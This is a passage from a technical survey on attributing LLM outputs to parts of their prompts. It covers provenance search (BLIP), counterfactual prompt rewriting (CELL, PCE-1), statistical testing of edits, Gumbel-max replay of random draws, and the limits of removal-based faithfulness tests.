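*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system that searches for small sufficient sets. One motivation was a project in which journalists extract officers' names from about 1.5 million pages of police records on the use of force. A journalist who gets a name from a 35-page document wants to check it without reading all 35 pages.

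BLIP looks for "verifiable provenance", a selection of sentences, in their original order, from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. If the wording differs, a language model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. In a test on 2,000 pairs of texts, such judges were right about 94% of the time. The method also needs the model to answer consistently. With random sampling turned off, 97% to 99.8% of repeated answers were equivalent.

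BLIP first discards most of the text. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, using either embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or a language model's scores. BLIP can then add blocks in order of rank until the model gives the original answer again. This takes little compute if the top one or two blocks are enough, but the model rereads the earlier blocks each time, so reaching the tenth block means reading 55 blocks in total. Alternatively, BLIP can use a binary search, which tests about half of the ranked blocks, then tries more or fewer depending on the result, and takes at most five runs. The recommended version adds blocks one at a time and switches to binary search after about eight.

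BLIP then trims the remaining sentences, working backwards from the end. It can try deleting one sentence at a time, or it can start with one, double the number after each success, and return to one after a failure. Either way, it repeats this until a full pass deletes nothing. Working backwards saves money because successive prompts begin with the same text, and vendors charge less for text that the model has just processed. The two ways of ranking, two ways of choosing blocks and two ways of trimming give eight basic strategies.

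### What "minimal" guarantees

Lin and colleagues call a sufficient set of sentences minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer, even if removing two at once might not. They call a set "strictly minimal" if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the rest of this discussion, "minimal" means strictly minimal.

BLIP always returns a set that passes the single-sentence test. The paper also states a theorem that such a set is strictly minimal if the task is weakly monotonic, meaning that any sufficient set can grow to the full text one sentence at a time without changing the answer. The theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that a smaller sufficient set can grow into the set BLIP returned, but the definition only guarantees that it can grow into the full text.

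A four-sentence text shows the gap. Suppose that, apart from the full text, only the sets {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} give the answer. The task is weakly monotonic, because {1} can grow to the full text by adding 4, then 2, then 3 without losing the answer, and the other sets can grow in the same way. But if BLIP trims the full text from the end, it deletes sentence 4, cannot delete any of the others, and returns three sentences even though sentence 1 alone gives the answer. This cannot happen under full monotonicity, because deleting a single surplus sentence would always keep the answer.

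Lin and colleagues tested full monotonicity by adding randomly chosen sentences from the text to minimal sets. On average, about 90% of the enlarged sets still gave the answer, ranging from 81% to 98% across models and datasets. They present this as the share of tasks that are monotonic, but a task is monotonic only if every enlarged set still gives the answer, so the true share could be much lower.

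### How well BLIP works

The tests used seven datasets. Two contain questions about Wikipedia articles, and three others cover scientific papers, legal contracts and medical research. The tests used 500 questions from each of these five. The last two datasets contain 100 questions each about large tables. The main results are for GPT-4o mini.

BLIP's reported accuracy, the share of its selections that reproduce the answer, is 1.0. The best alternative with selections of similar size was to ask GPT-4o which sentences contributed to the answer, and this averaged 0.74. The paper's gain of "over 30%" is relative, and the absolute difference is 26 percentage points. BLIP returns only selections that have already been shown to reproduce the answer, and returning the whole document would also score 1.0. The shortness of BLIP's selections, which averaged between 3% and 11% of the text, matters more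 than their accuracy.

The tables provide stronger evidence because they come with a list of the rows behind each answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions. When three language models listed the rows themselves, they gave exactly the right rows for 58% to 83% of the questions.

With the recommended strategy, finding a set cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. It took about 8 seconds for a scientific paper, excluding the time to build the embeddings. Starting from the full paper and deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question.

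A set of parts from the prompt can reproduce an answer without justifying it. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The answer is 3, but the number 3 alone has the same average. Yes-or-no questions, which made up 71% of the questions about contracts, carry a similar risk because a fragment of the text may produce the right word by luck.

### One answer, several minimal sets

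A scientific paper may state its publication year in two places and also cite another work from the same year. Any of these three passages can lead a model to the right year, but only the first two support it. If BLIP happens to return the citation, the user may wrongly conclude that the answer is unsupported.

BLIP can look for several minimal sets. It splits the text in half, checks whether each half gives the same answer, and continues with the most promising part. When a part gives the answer but neither of its halves does, or when only one block is left, BLIP trims that part to a minimal set and moves on to another part. Searching for up to five sets instead of one raised the computation required from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that needed to answer the original question.

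The researchers note that this search may miss some sets, such as those that span both halves of the text. Suppose the quantity and one copy of the price are in the first half and the other copy is in the second. The first half is enough by itself, so BLIP then searches within each half and never tests the quantity with the second copy of the price.

In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues find one sufficient set for a classifier's decision, mask it, and search the rest of the input for another. They repeat this until what is left no longer gives the same decision. Masking all the sets therefore changes the decision, so together they form a counterfactual set, though it may not be minimal.

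These sets never overlap, so the method can miss other sets of words that are also enough for the same answer. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which simple rules score the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." The words "Tastes" and "good" are enough for the score, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing". The method finds only one of these pairs because they share a word.

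Camburu and colleagues also show that a set of words can be sufficient only because the other words were removed. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" remain, the rules apply "amazing" to the taste and give the original score. Even a complete list of minimal sets can therefore include some that played no part in the original output.

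So one output can have several correct explanations, and a tool that reports one of them gives no information about the rest. BLIP's default setting and JoPA, which returns a single set of fixed size, both have this limit. For small yes-or-no decision rules, software can list every minimal sufficient set, as *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) does to grade the explanations that language models give. Long prompts may have too many sets to list usefully. If an answer needs four facts and the prompt states each one three times, there are 81 minimal sufficient sets but only four minimal counterfactual sets, each containing the three copies of one fact. If monotonicity holds, the four counterfactual sets carry the same information as the 81 sufficient sets and are much easier to read.

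A tool could also report which units appear in every minimal sufficient set. By the overlap rule, these are the units whose removal alone changes the answer. The tool can find them without listing every set, by taking any one minimal sufficient set and deleting each of its units in turn from the full prompt. This takes three runs for a set of three. If deleting a unit changes the answer, nothing else in the prompt can take its place. Otherwise something can, and the tool should tell the user so. For the two emails, it would report that either one is enough, so neither is necessary.

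This check also relies on monotonicity. In the meeting example, it would test only sentence A and miss sentence C, whose removal also changes the answer. To find sentences like C, the tool would also have to test removals from the rest of the prompt.

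## Testing an explanation by rewriting the prompt

If a set of words led to a reply, changing those words should change the reply. The methods described so far mostly check this by removing text. People editing a prompt usually replace text instead, which can give a different result. Suppose two emails in a prompt say that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, and the user asks for the date.

| Edit (invented) | What the prompt then contains | Likely reply |
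|---|---|---|
| Delete one email | One date, Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Change one email to Thursday | Two conflicting dates | Either date, or a remark that they conflict |
| Delete both emails | No date | A guess, or a request for more information |
| Change both emails to Thursday | One date, Thursday | Thursday |

Deleting text from a prompt tests whether the reply depends on that text being there, while rewriting it tests whether the reply changes with its content. A model asked for the capital of France will name Paris even if the sentence stating this is deleted from the prompt, but changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in that sentence might change the answer. Rewriting can also hide redundancy. If several emails give the same date, deleting one leaves the reply unchanged, but changing the date in one creates a conflict that can alter the reply, so each email seems to matter by itself.

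Deleting words from a prompt often leaves it ungrammatical, and the broken grammar can itself change the reply. A fluent rewrite avoids this problem, but the new words have effects of their own. If a user changes "doctor" to "pirate" in a request for a story and the story gains a ship, the ship comes from "pirate", not from the absence of "doctor". A rewrite therefore supports only a comparative claim, such as that the story has a hospital because the prompt said "doctor" rather than "pirate".

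### How CELL finds a rewrite

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model under study edits the prompt itself. CELL, which Luss and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CELL your Model*, uses a second model to write the edits. CELL searches for a small edit that changes the reply in a way the user has chosen. The edited prompt and its reply together form the explanation.

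CELL splits the prompt into pieces of one or more consecutive words. It blanks out some pieces, and a smaller language model fills the gaps with words that fit the surrounding text. The model under study then replies to the edited prompt, and a scoring program compares this reply with the original reply. CELL needs only the text of the replies, so it also works on models whose output probabilities are unavailable.

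The score determines what the explanation is about. CELL looks for an edit that makes the model contradict its original reply if it uses a contradiction score, or one that leads to a reply people would like less if it uses a preference score. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that lets CELL users choose between these and two other scores. One checks whether the new reply still follows from the original, and the other rewards a large change in wording but penalises the number of edits.

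Even a short prompt has too many combinations of pieces to try them all, and each gap can be filled in many ways. CELL therefore has two search methods. The simpler one chooses pieces to change one step at a time, which works for short prompts but takes too many model calls for long ones. The other is limited to a fixed number of calls. It starts with many edited prompts and keeps the most promising as starting points for further edits. Each round has fewer starting points and tries more edits of each, so the later calls go to the edits most likely to succeed.

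In one demonstration, Luss and colleagues used CELL on a chatbot that answers questions about a company's conduct rules. A user asked whether an employee could do consulting work for a competitor with senior approval, and the chatbot said no. CELL made three changes to the prompt, and the chatbot then said yes. One change replaced "is a competitor" with "is not part", and the other two were in the phrase about whose approval the employee needed. The explanation does not show which of the three reversed the answer. The competitor phrase is the obvious candidate, and one more call to the chatbot with only that phrase changed would have tested it.

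Another demonstration shows that rewriting a question can change what the answer to it means, whereas deleting the question would leave the answer without context. A user reported that a roommate was having a breakdown, the assistant asked whether the roommate was harming anyone, and the user said yes. The model advised calling emergency services. When CELL changed the assistant's question to whether the roommate was talking about anyone, the "yes" became much less alarming, and the model suggested offering support and a helpline.

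### What the CELL tests measured

The main tests used two Llama 2 chat models from 2023 and 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of short chatbot prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which CELL found a successful edit. The edit size is the number of word changes divided by the number of words in the prompt. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model with the preference score. Each entry lists the step-by-step search first and the budgeted search second.

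| Words per piece | Flip rate | Edit size | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% / 88% | 0.12 / 0.15 | 25.3 / 13.5 |
| 2 | 94% / 97% | 0.16 / 0.21 | 13.2 / 13.5 |
| 3 | 92% / 93% | 0.23 / 0.28 | 9.2 / 12.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with flip rates between 89% and 95%. Using larger pieces takes fewer calls, but the edits are bigger and the explanation is less precise. Luss and colleagues also tested the budgeted search on 250 news articles with a small summarisation model, and longer articles took more calls. They acknowledge that the search samples places to edit at random, so in a long document it may never reach the short passage that contains the answer.

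A flip rate of about 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preference score makes flips easy to get. According to Wei and colleagues, it rates both replies as answers to the original prompt. If an edit turns a question about Rome into one about Milan, a good reply about Milan is a poor answer to the original question, so the edit counts as a flip even though the quality of the model's replies has not changed. The contradiction score has a similar weakness, since two correct answers to different questions can contradict each other.

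Chance may also produce some of the flips. If the model samples its replies at random, a second reply to the unaltered prompt may be worse than the first. Suppose this happens 5% of the time. A search that makes 13 calls would then find at least one "successful" edit for 49% of prompts, even if no edit had any effect. Rerunning the unaltered prompt 13 times and keeping the worst reply would give the right baseline.

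### Explaining a trait instead of a wording

Goethals and colleagues measure a trait of the replies, such as toxicity, over several runs. They name four obstacles to applying counterfactual explanations to generated text:

- The output is a text and not a decision, so it is unclear what counts as a change.
- The order and grammar of the prompt matter, so a method cannot treat it as a loose collection of features.
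- The explanation depends on which pieces the method replaces and on what it puts in their place.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs.

A classifier turns the language model's text into a score, which deals with the first obstacle, and combining the scores of several replies deals with the last. The user chooses the units and the replacement. The tests use a row of underscores as the replacement.

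Goethals and colleagues' search algorithm, PCE-1, first scores the original prompt and stops if the trait does not reach the user's threshold. It then masks each unit in turn, and any unit whose masking brings the score below the threshold is an explanation. Next it tests combinations of the remaining units, starting with the smallest and, within each size, with those whose units had the largest effects alone. After a combination succeeds, the algorithm discards every larger one that contains it. In the tests it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

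If two sentences are redundant, meaning each can cause the trait on its own, masking either one alone has little effect, so the search tests the pair late. A prompt of 30 sentences has 435 pairs, and testing them all at ten replies each takes 4,350 replies. The search may well run out of time before it reaches the right pair.

### What the case studies found

Goethals and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B. In the first study, the models continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that led to right-leaning articles in most of ten runs, and an explanation had to bring the number of right-leaning articles below five.

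A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate led each model to write eight right-leaning articles out of ten. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced this to three, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, masking any one of "Trump", "accusation", "challenges" or even "to" reduced it to one or zero.

The word "to" is unlikely to have made the articles lean right. OLMo averaged 4.77 explanations per headline, out of a maximum of five, and the explanations averaged 1.04 words each, so masking any of several words was usually enough to change the result. The underscores may be responsible, because a headline with a blank looks like a quiz question or damaged text, and the model may continue it differently whichever word is missing. Adding underscores to a headline without removing a word would test this.

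The researchers also checked whether the explanations hold for new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, and picked 100 headlines that contained many of these words but were not used in the search. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the share fell to 31.4%. This is better evidence than the results for single headlines, because the words also predicted the lean of articles for new headlines. But the researchers did not run a control in which they replaced other words in the same headlines.

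Their study of sentiment did include such a control. The models continued long story prompts that usually led to negative text, and the explanations were made up of whole sentences from the prompts. Joint sets mattered most in this study, where explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations reduced OLMo's negative sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

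The scores varied widely between stories, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so confirming a gap of 0.03 would take more than 2,000 stories in each group unless the comparison were paired. The comparison may also hide some real difference, because the random sentence was itself part of an explanation 31.6% of the time.

The toxicity study shows that the method is less reliable for rare outputs. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and explained those that most often produced toxic text. An explanation had to bring the number of toxic replies below 5 in 100. With OLMo, one prompt about a Confederate flag gave 6 toxic replies in 100, and masking single words reduced this to 0 or 1. But the prompt was chosen because it had produced many toxic replies, so its true rate may be lower than 6%. If the true rate is 3%, masking a word that has no effect would still leave 0 or 1 toxic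 replies 19% of the time, so about three of the prompt's 17 words would give this result by chance.

Goethals and colleagues also built new test prompts from words in the explanations. These led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words in the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original collection. If each figure comes from 100 new prompts, the gap between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance.

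When no edit changes the trait, the algorithm finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is also informative, since a model may lean in one political direction regardless of the prompt.

### Why one changed reply proves little

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and an edit to the prompt lowers this to 40%. Running each version once gives two different answers 52% of the time, but running the original prompt twice also gives two different answers 48% of the time. A changed answer is therefore almost as likely without the edit as with it.

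Small samples have the same problem. With ten replies to each version, there is a 24% chance that the edited prompt will produce at least as many yeses as the original, even though its true rate is 20 points lower. A search makes this worse because it tests many edits. Suppose a headline's true rate of right-leaning articles is 60%, and an edit counts as an explanation if it brings the number of right-leaning articles below five in ten. Masking a word that has no effect will pass this test 17% of the time. If a headline has ten such words and each is masked separately, the chance of at least one false explanation is 84%. The drops in the Kennedy example are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop from 6 to 4 could be.

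JoPA and most of the attribution methods score the original output under the edited prompt, which avoids sampling noise. But this measures only how much less probable the original wording has become. A user has to generate new replies to find out whether they would still be toxic or still give the same date.

### Comparing many replies with a statistical test

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares whole collections of replies. The method first appeared in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024). It needs only a way to measure how similar two replies are in meaning, not a classifier for a particular trait.

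With 20 replies to each version of the prompt, the method first computes the similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt. This gives 190 numbers, which show how much the replies vary without any edit. It then compares every original reply with every reply to the edited prompt, which gives 400 numbers. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of numbers should have similar distributions. The method measures the difference between these distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure for this purpose.

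Some difference will appear by chance, so the method estimates how large chance differences tend to be. It splits all 40 replies at random into two groups of 20 and recomputes the divergence, many times over. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the original one. The method has to shuffle whole replies rather than similarity scores, because each reply contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

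Rauba and colleagues tried this on a medical question by adding an instruction to answer in a particular role, such as a doctor, a nurse, a comedian or a child. They expected the four non-medical roles to change the answer and the four medical roles not to. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but only two of the four non-medical roles did. With GPT-3.5, three of the non-medical roles did. The researchers conclude that smaller models don't show the expected pattern and are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B, which they count as small, fits the pattern as well as GPT-3.5 does.

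The divergence is hard to interpret. For GPT-4, the medical roles scored between 0.20 and 0.25 without being significant, so a value of 0.2 may not indicate any effect. When the test finds no effect, the edit may have none, or the sample may be too small to detect it. Rauba and colleagues also found that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts, which matters when testing one passage among hundreds.

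The study made 72 comparisons, and 18 were significant at the usual 5% level. About four would be expected by chance if no role had any effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so someone testing ten edits would accept only those with a p-value below 0.5%.

### How many replies are enough

For a trait that each reply either has or lacks, a textbook formula gives the number of replies needed for each version of the prompt. Let p and q be the two rates. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

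n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 60% and 40%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and the squared difference is 0.04. The result is 7.85 × 12, or about 95 replies to each version.

| Comparison | Replies per version |
|---|---|
| 60% against 40% | 95 |
| 60% against 50% | 385 |
| 60% against 40%, with a correction for ten edits | 160 |
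| 6% against 1% | 209 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many replies, while correcting for ten tests takes only about two thirds more. The ten replies per version in the political and sentiment studies are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 10%, but not one from 60% to 40%. Even the 100 replies in the toxicity study are too few to reliably detect a drop from 6% to 1%.

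To show that two units have a joint effect, or interaction, an experimenter compares four versions of the prompt: the original, one with only the first unit edited, one with only the second edited, and one with both edited. The interaction combines four noisy rates instead of two, so detecting it takes about twice as many replies per version as detecting one unit's effect of the same size.

### Replaying the same random draws

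A language model's randomness comes from the software that picks each token, and an experimenter who controls this software can reuse the same random draws with the edited prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a procedure known as Gumbel-max sampling. It draws a random number U for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

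log P(token) + U

Adding an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log probability, then choosing the token with the highest total, selects each token with the probability the model gives it. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the draws are 0.3 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The totals are −0.21 and −0.42, so the model answers "yes". If an edited prompt swaps the two probabilities, the same draws give totals of −0.62 and −0.01, and the answer changes to "no".

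Over many draws, 40% of the replays give "yes" under both prompts, 40% give "no" under both, 20% change from "yes" to "no", and none change from "no" to "yes". This is an example of what Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability, which means that the original token stays unless another token has become more likely relative to it. If the software is otherwise deterministic, replaying the original prompt with the same draws always reproduces the original output, so any difference must come from the edit.

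That makes a single replay more informative than a single rerun, but it still does not show that the edit matters much. Almost any edit shifts the probabilities slightly. If the shift gives each token just a 1% chance of changing, a 200-token reply will change somewhere 87% of the time. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the reply may differ too.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with a story about a ship's captain named Lyra, who finds treasure and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The new text matched the original for one sentence and the opening words of the next, then diverged, and the captain was reunited with her lost love. This single result doesn't show that the name Maeve leads to happy endings. Testing that would require replaying the change with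 many different sets of draws and counting how many stories end happily.

Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, works only if the model regenerates the whole reply. If it starts partway through, as in the Maeve story, the first new token gets the draw used for the first token of the original reply. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. In tests on 2,000 user questions with two models, replayed text stayed closer to the original than freshly sampled text did.

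*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for texts whose random draws nobody saved. At each step, the chosen token must have had the largest total of score and draw, which rules out many combinations of draws. The method samples from the remaining combinations and uses them to generate what the model might have written after a change. The paper applies this to changes inside the model, but the same reasoning covers changes to the prompt.

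They also distinguish an intervention from a counterfactual. In the yes-or-no example, the intervention is to run the edited prompt with new random draws, which gives "yes" 40% of the time. The counterfactual is what the edited prompt would have given in place of one particular reply, using the same random draws. If that reply was "yes", the edited prompt would still have given "yes" 67% of the time, because 40 of every 60 original yeses stay the same.

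The 67% depends on the sampling procedure. A program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" for the lowest numbers if "yes" has a probability of at least one half, and for the highest numbers otherwise. It would then say "yes" below 0.6 under the original prompt and above 0.6 under the edited one. The rates are still 60% and 40%, but every original "yes" becomes a "no". Sampling from the two prompts can't show which procedure the program uses, however many samples are drawn. As Ravfogel and colleagues explain, someone who doesn't know the procedure has to assume one.

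Gumbel-max sampling is a natural assumption because the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works this way. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token the model first produced. In this example, it raises the probability of "yes" from 40% to 67%. This suits a user who wants the smallest change to a text. The rates from fresh runs are safer for measuring how strongly an edit affects the model, because they do not depend on the assumption.

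Shared draws also reduce the number of samples needed for a comparison, and this use requires no claim about what would have happened to a particular reply. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) uses them to compare different models on the same questions, and needs up to 75% fewer samples. The rates stay the same, but chance affects both sides alike, so some of it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. In the yes-or-no example, the variance of the difference falls from 0.48 to 0.16, and an exact test needs about 40 pairs of replies instead of 95 replies to each version. The saving will usually be smaller for long replies, because the shared draws stop lining up once the texts diverge.

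A system that acts on the world also has randomness outside the model. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study a model that configures a simulated mobile network and reports the results. To predict what a different request would have led to, they reuse the model's random draws and estimate the state of the network from the first run. Their predictions of network speed had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request on the same system. The rerun did worse because the network conditions were different.

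### A test for a claimed joint set

The following test combines the checks discussed above. It applies when a method has identified a set of prompt units as the joint cause of some trait in the replies. It assumes that the experimenter chose the trait, how to measure it and the number of replies before seeing any results.

1. Run the original prompt again, with as many replies as each edited version will get. This gives the rate to compare with, free from the luck that may have drawn attention to the prompt in the first place.
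2. Edit each unit in the set alone. If one of these edits removes the trait, the set is larger than it needs to be.
3. Edit all the units together. For a set of three or more, also try leaving out one unit at a time, to see whether the full set is necessary.
4. Edit random sets of the same number of units, similar in length and position to the claimed ones. These show how much any edit of that size would do.
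5. Repeat the edits with different replacement text. Include a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, which should leave the trait in place if the content of the units is what matters.
6. Repeat the decisive comparisons with fresh replies.

The last step matters most when a search produced the set. Suppose a search tests 200 pairs that have no effect, with ten replies each and a true rate of 60%. Two or three of the pairs will have a rate of 20% or less by chance, and the search will report those. With a hundred fresh replies, their rates would return to around 60%. The correction for multiple tests then only needs to cover the few sets in the final check, not all 200.

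In one version of the test, the experimenter replaces emails with unrelated ones. In the other, the experimenter keeps the emails but changes one detail, which is the date for the two emails about the parcel. The next table shows how many of 100 replies give Tuesday as the date when the experimenter applies the test to those two emails.

| Emails edited (invented) | Replaced with an unrelated email | One detail changed |
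|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| First delivery email | 91 | 52 |
| Second delivery email | 93 | 47 |
| Both delivery emails | 3 | 1 |
| Two other emails, average of five pairs | 95 | 94 |

In both versions, editing both emails nearly eliminates the answer and editing other emails does not, which confirms that the pair determines it. The versions differ on how the two emails combine. With unrelated replacements, editing each email alone removes the answer from 5 and 3 replies, and editing both removes it from 93, so 85 of the 93 are due to editing them together. The margin of error is about 9, so the two emails are clearly redundant.

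Changing the date in one email reduces the number of replies by 44, changing it in the other reduces it by 49, and changing both reduces it by 95. That is only 2 more than the sum of the separate reductions, with a margin of error of about 15, so the emails seem to contribute separately. The model treats the emails the same way in both versions, but changing one date creates a conflict that replacing the email does not. A claim that two units act jointly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edit used to test it.

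## Whether removal tests measure what influenced the model

Most of the evidence for prompt explanations comes from removal tests. Researchers remove the parts of the prompt identified in an explanation, run the model again, and treat a large change in the output as a sign that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what influenced the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how understandable an explanation looks to people. Removal tests don't depend on people's impressions, but they can still mislead. The output may change because the edited prompt is odd, or the test may measure a kind of change that the explanation isn't about.

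### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for models that classify text, popularised two removal scores. If S is the set of units that an explanation names, N is the full prompt and v is the value function, then

comprehensiveness(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

sufficiency loss(S) = v(N) − v(S)

Comprehensiveness is how much the output degrades when the named units are removed, so a good explanation scores high. Sufficiency loss is how much it degrades when only those units are kept, so a good explanation scores low. The table applies both measures to the earlier invented prompt, which has two emails that give the same delivery date and an unrelated sentence that contributes 3.

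| Set named by the explanation (invented) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery email | 2 | 5 |
| Both delivery emails | 30 | 3 |
| The unrelated sentence | 3 | 30 |

Comprehensiveness alone ranks the unrelated sentence above a single email, and sufficiency loss is almost the same for one email as for the pair. The price and the quantity each have a comprehensiveness of 29, which looks excellent, and only the sufficiency loss of 29 shows that either one alone is an incomplete explanation.

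A deletion curve tests a ranking instead of a set. The experimenter removes the top unit, then the top two, and so on, and records the loss each time. Leave-one-out scores rank the unrelated sentence first, which gives losses of 3, 5 and 33, an average of 13.7. A ranking that puts the two emails first gives 2, 30 and 33, an average of 21.7. The ranking that keeps the emails together correctly scores higher on the full curve, but the result can depend on where the test stops, since after one removal leave-one-out scores higher, by 3 to 2.

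### Grading a method on the quantity it maximises

JoPA's probability ratio is close to the quantity its search minimises, so a good ratio mainly shows that the search works. The same is true of any method that searches for the set with the highest comprehensiveness and is then evaluated on comprehensiveness.

Suppose that no token in a 100-token prompt influences the reply, but deleting any pair of tokens makes the prompt odd in its own way and shifts the reply's log-probability by a random amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, the one whose deletion lowers the log-probability most will lower it by about 11, which makes the reply some 60,000 times less probable. A researcher who compared this pair with randomly chosen pairs would wrongly conclude that the search had found a strong joint cause.

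*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does not use token probabilities to compare its method with methods that have access to the model's internals, on the grounds that the test would be circular. Several of those methods, including leave-one-out, score sentences by the same log-probabilities that the test would measure. The study instead compares new replies by meaning. This also helps avoid circularity in testing its own method, because the interpreter's training objective has the same form as a removal test, with an energy score in place of the log-probability.

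An independent check changes something that the search relied on. Earlier sections described two such checks: repeating the edit with different replacement text, and comparing the content of new replies. In a stricter check, researchers use the method to predict the effects of edits it has not tried, then make those edits. They can also plant a cause in the prompt and see whether the method finds it, as in the tests of TracLLM. But planted instructions tend to be blunt, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler influences. Researchers can also compare explanations with human labels, which are independent of the search, but agreement with them mostly measures how plausible an explanation seems to people.

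### Deletion, placeholders and infilling on one prompt

Deleting words often leaves a prompt that nobody would write. An invented example is the prompt "The clinic moved Ana's appointment from Monday to Thursday. Which day should Ana come?" The model answers "Thursday", and an experimenter wants to know whether that word in the prompt led to the answer.

| Edit | What the model reads | What else may affect the answer |
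|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "from Monday to." | Monday is now the only day in the prompt |
| Use a placeholder | "from Monday to ____." | The blank shows that a day belongs there |
| Fill the gap | "from Monday to Friday." | Friday is a new and competing answer |
| Delete the sentence | The question alone | The model no longer knows that there is an appointment |

"Thursday" will probably become less likely in all four cases, but for different reasons. After the deletion, part of the drop may come from "Monday", which the model would otherwise have ignored. The placeholder may lead the model to remark that the date is missing. The infilled version shows that the answer changes with the word in that position, which is strong evidence of influence, but the size of the drop partly reflects the influence of "Friday" itself.

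Infilling can also understate a word's effect when a model chooses the replacement, because the model will often put the original word back if the rest of the prompt makes it easy to guess. Suppose the infilling model restores "doctor" in 70% of the versions of a prompt that also mentions a patient. Averaged over all versions, the effect of "doctor" will look only 30% as large as it would if the infilling model never restored it. The experimenter can avoid this by rejecting the original word, or by blanking "doctor" and "patient" together.

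Deleting a word or token is more likely to make a prompt unnatural than deleting a whole passage. A prompt with four emails is as natural as one with five, so deleting an email rarely causes a problem unless another email refers to it. The control edits from the previous section also help account for the disruption, provided that they damage the prompt about as much as the deletion being tested. If removing "Thursday" lowers the output's log-probability by 6 and removing equally disruptive words lowers it by 4 on average, only about 2 of the drop is specific to "Thursday".

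Researchers first tried to solve the problem by retraining. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, trained new image classifiers on the altered pictures, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new classifiers were trained on pictures with gaps, the gaps could no longer explain the fall. Madsen and colleagues later adapted the approach to text. But retraining produces a different model from the one that needs explaining. If a fact appears twice, the new model can learn to use the remaining copy, even if the original model relied on the removed one. Retraining a large language model for every explanation would also be too expensive.

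In 2021, Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on inputs with missing words, so that the inputs in later removal tests would resemble the training data. They also treated explanation as a search for a good set of words. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned language models with random masking, which prepares a single model for many removal tests.

### Removals the model was trained on

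*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this remedy a requirement. It calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of edits to within a stated tolerance (agreement) and training has prepared the model for the edited inputs (validity). Ordinary next-word training doesn't usually include masked text, so on this account a removal test on a standard chat model mixes the effect of the missing word with the effect of an unfamiliar input.

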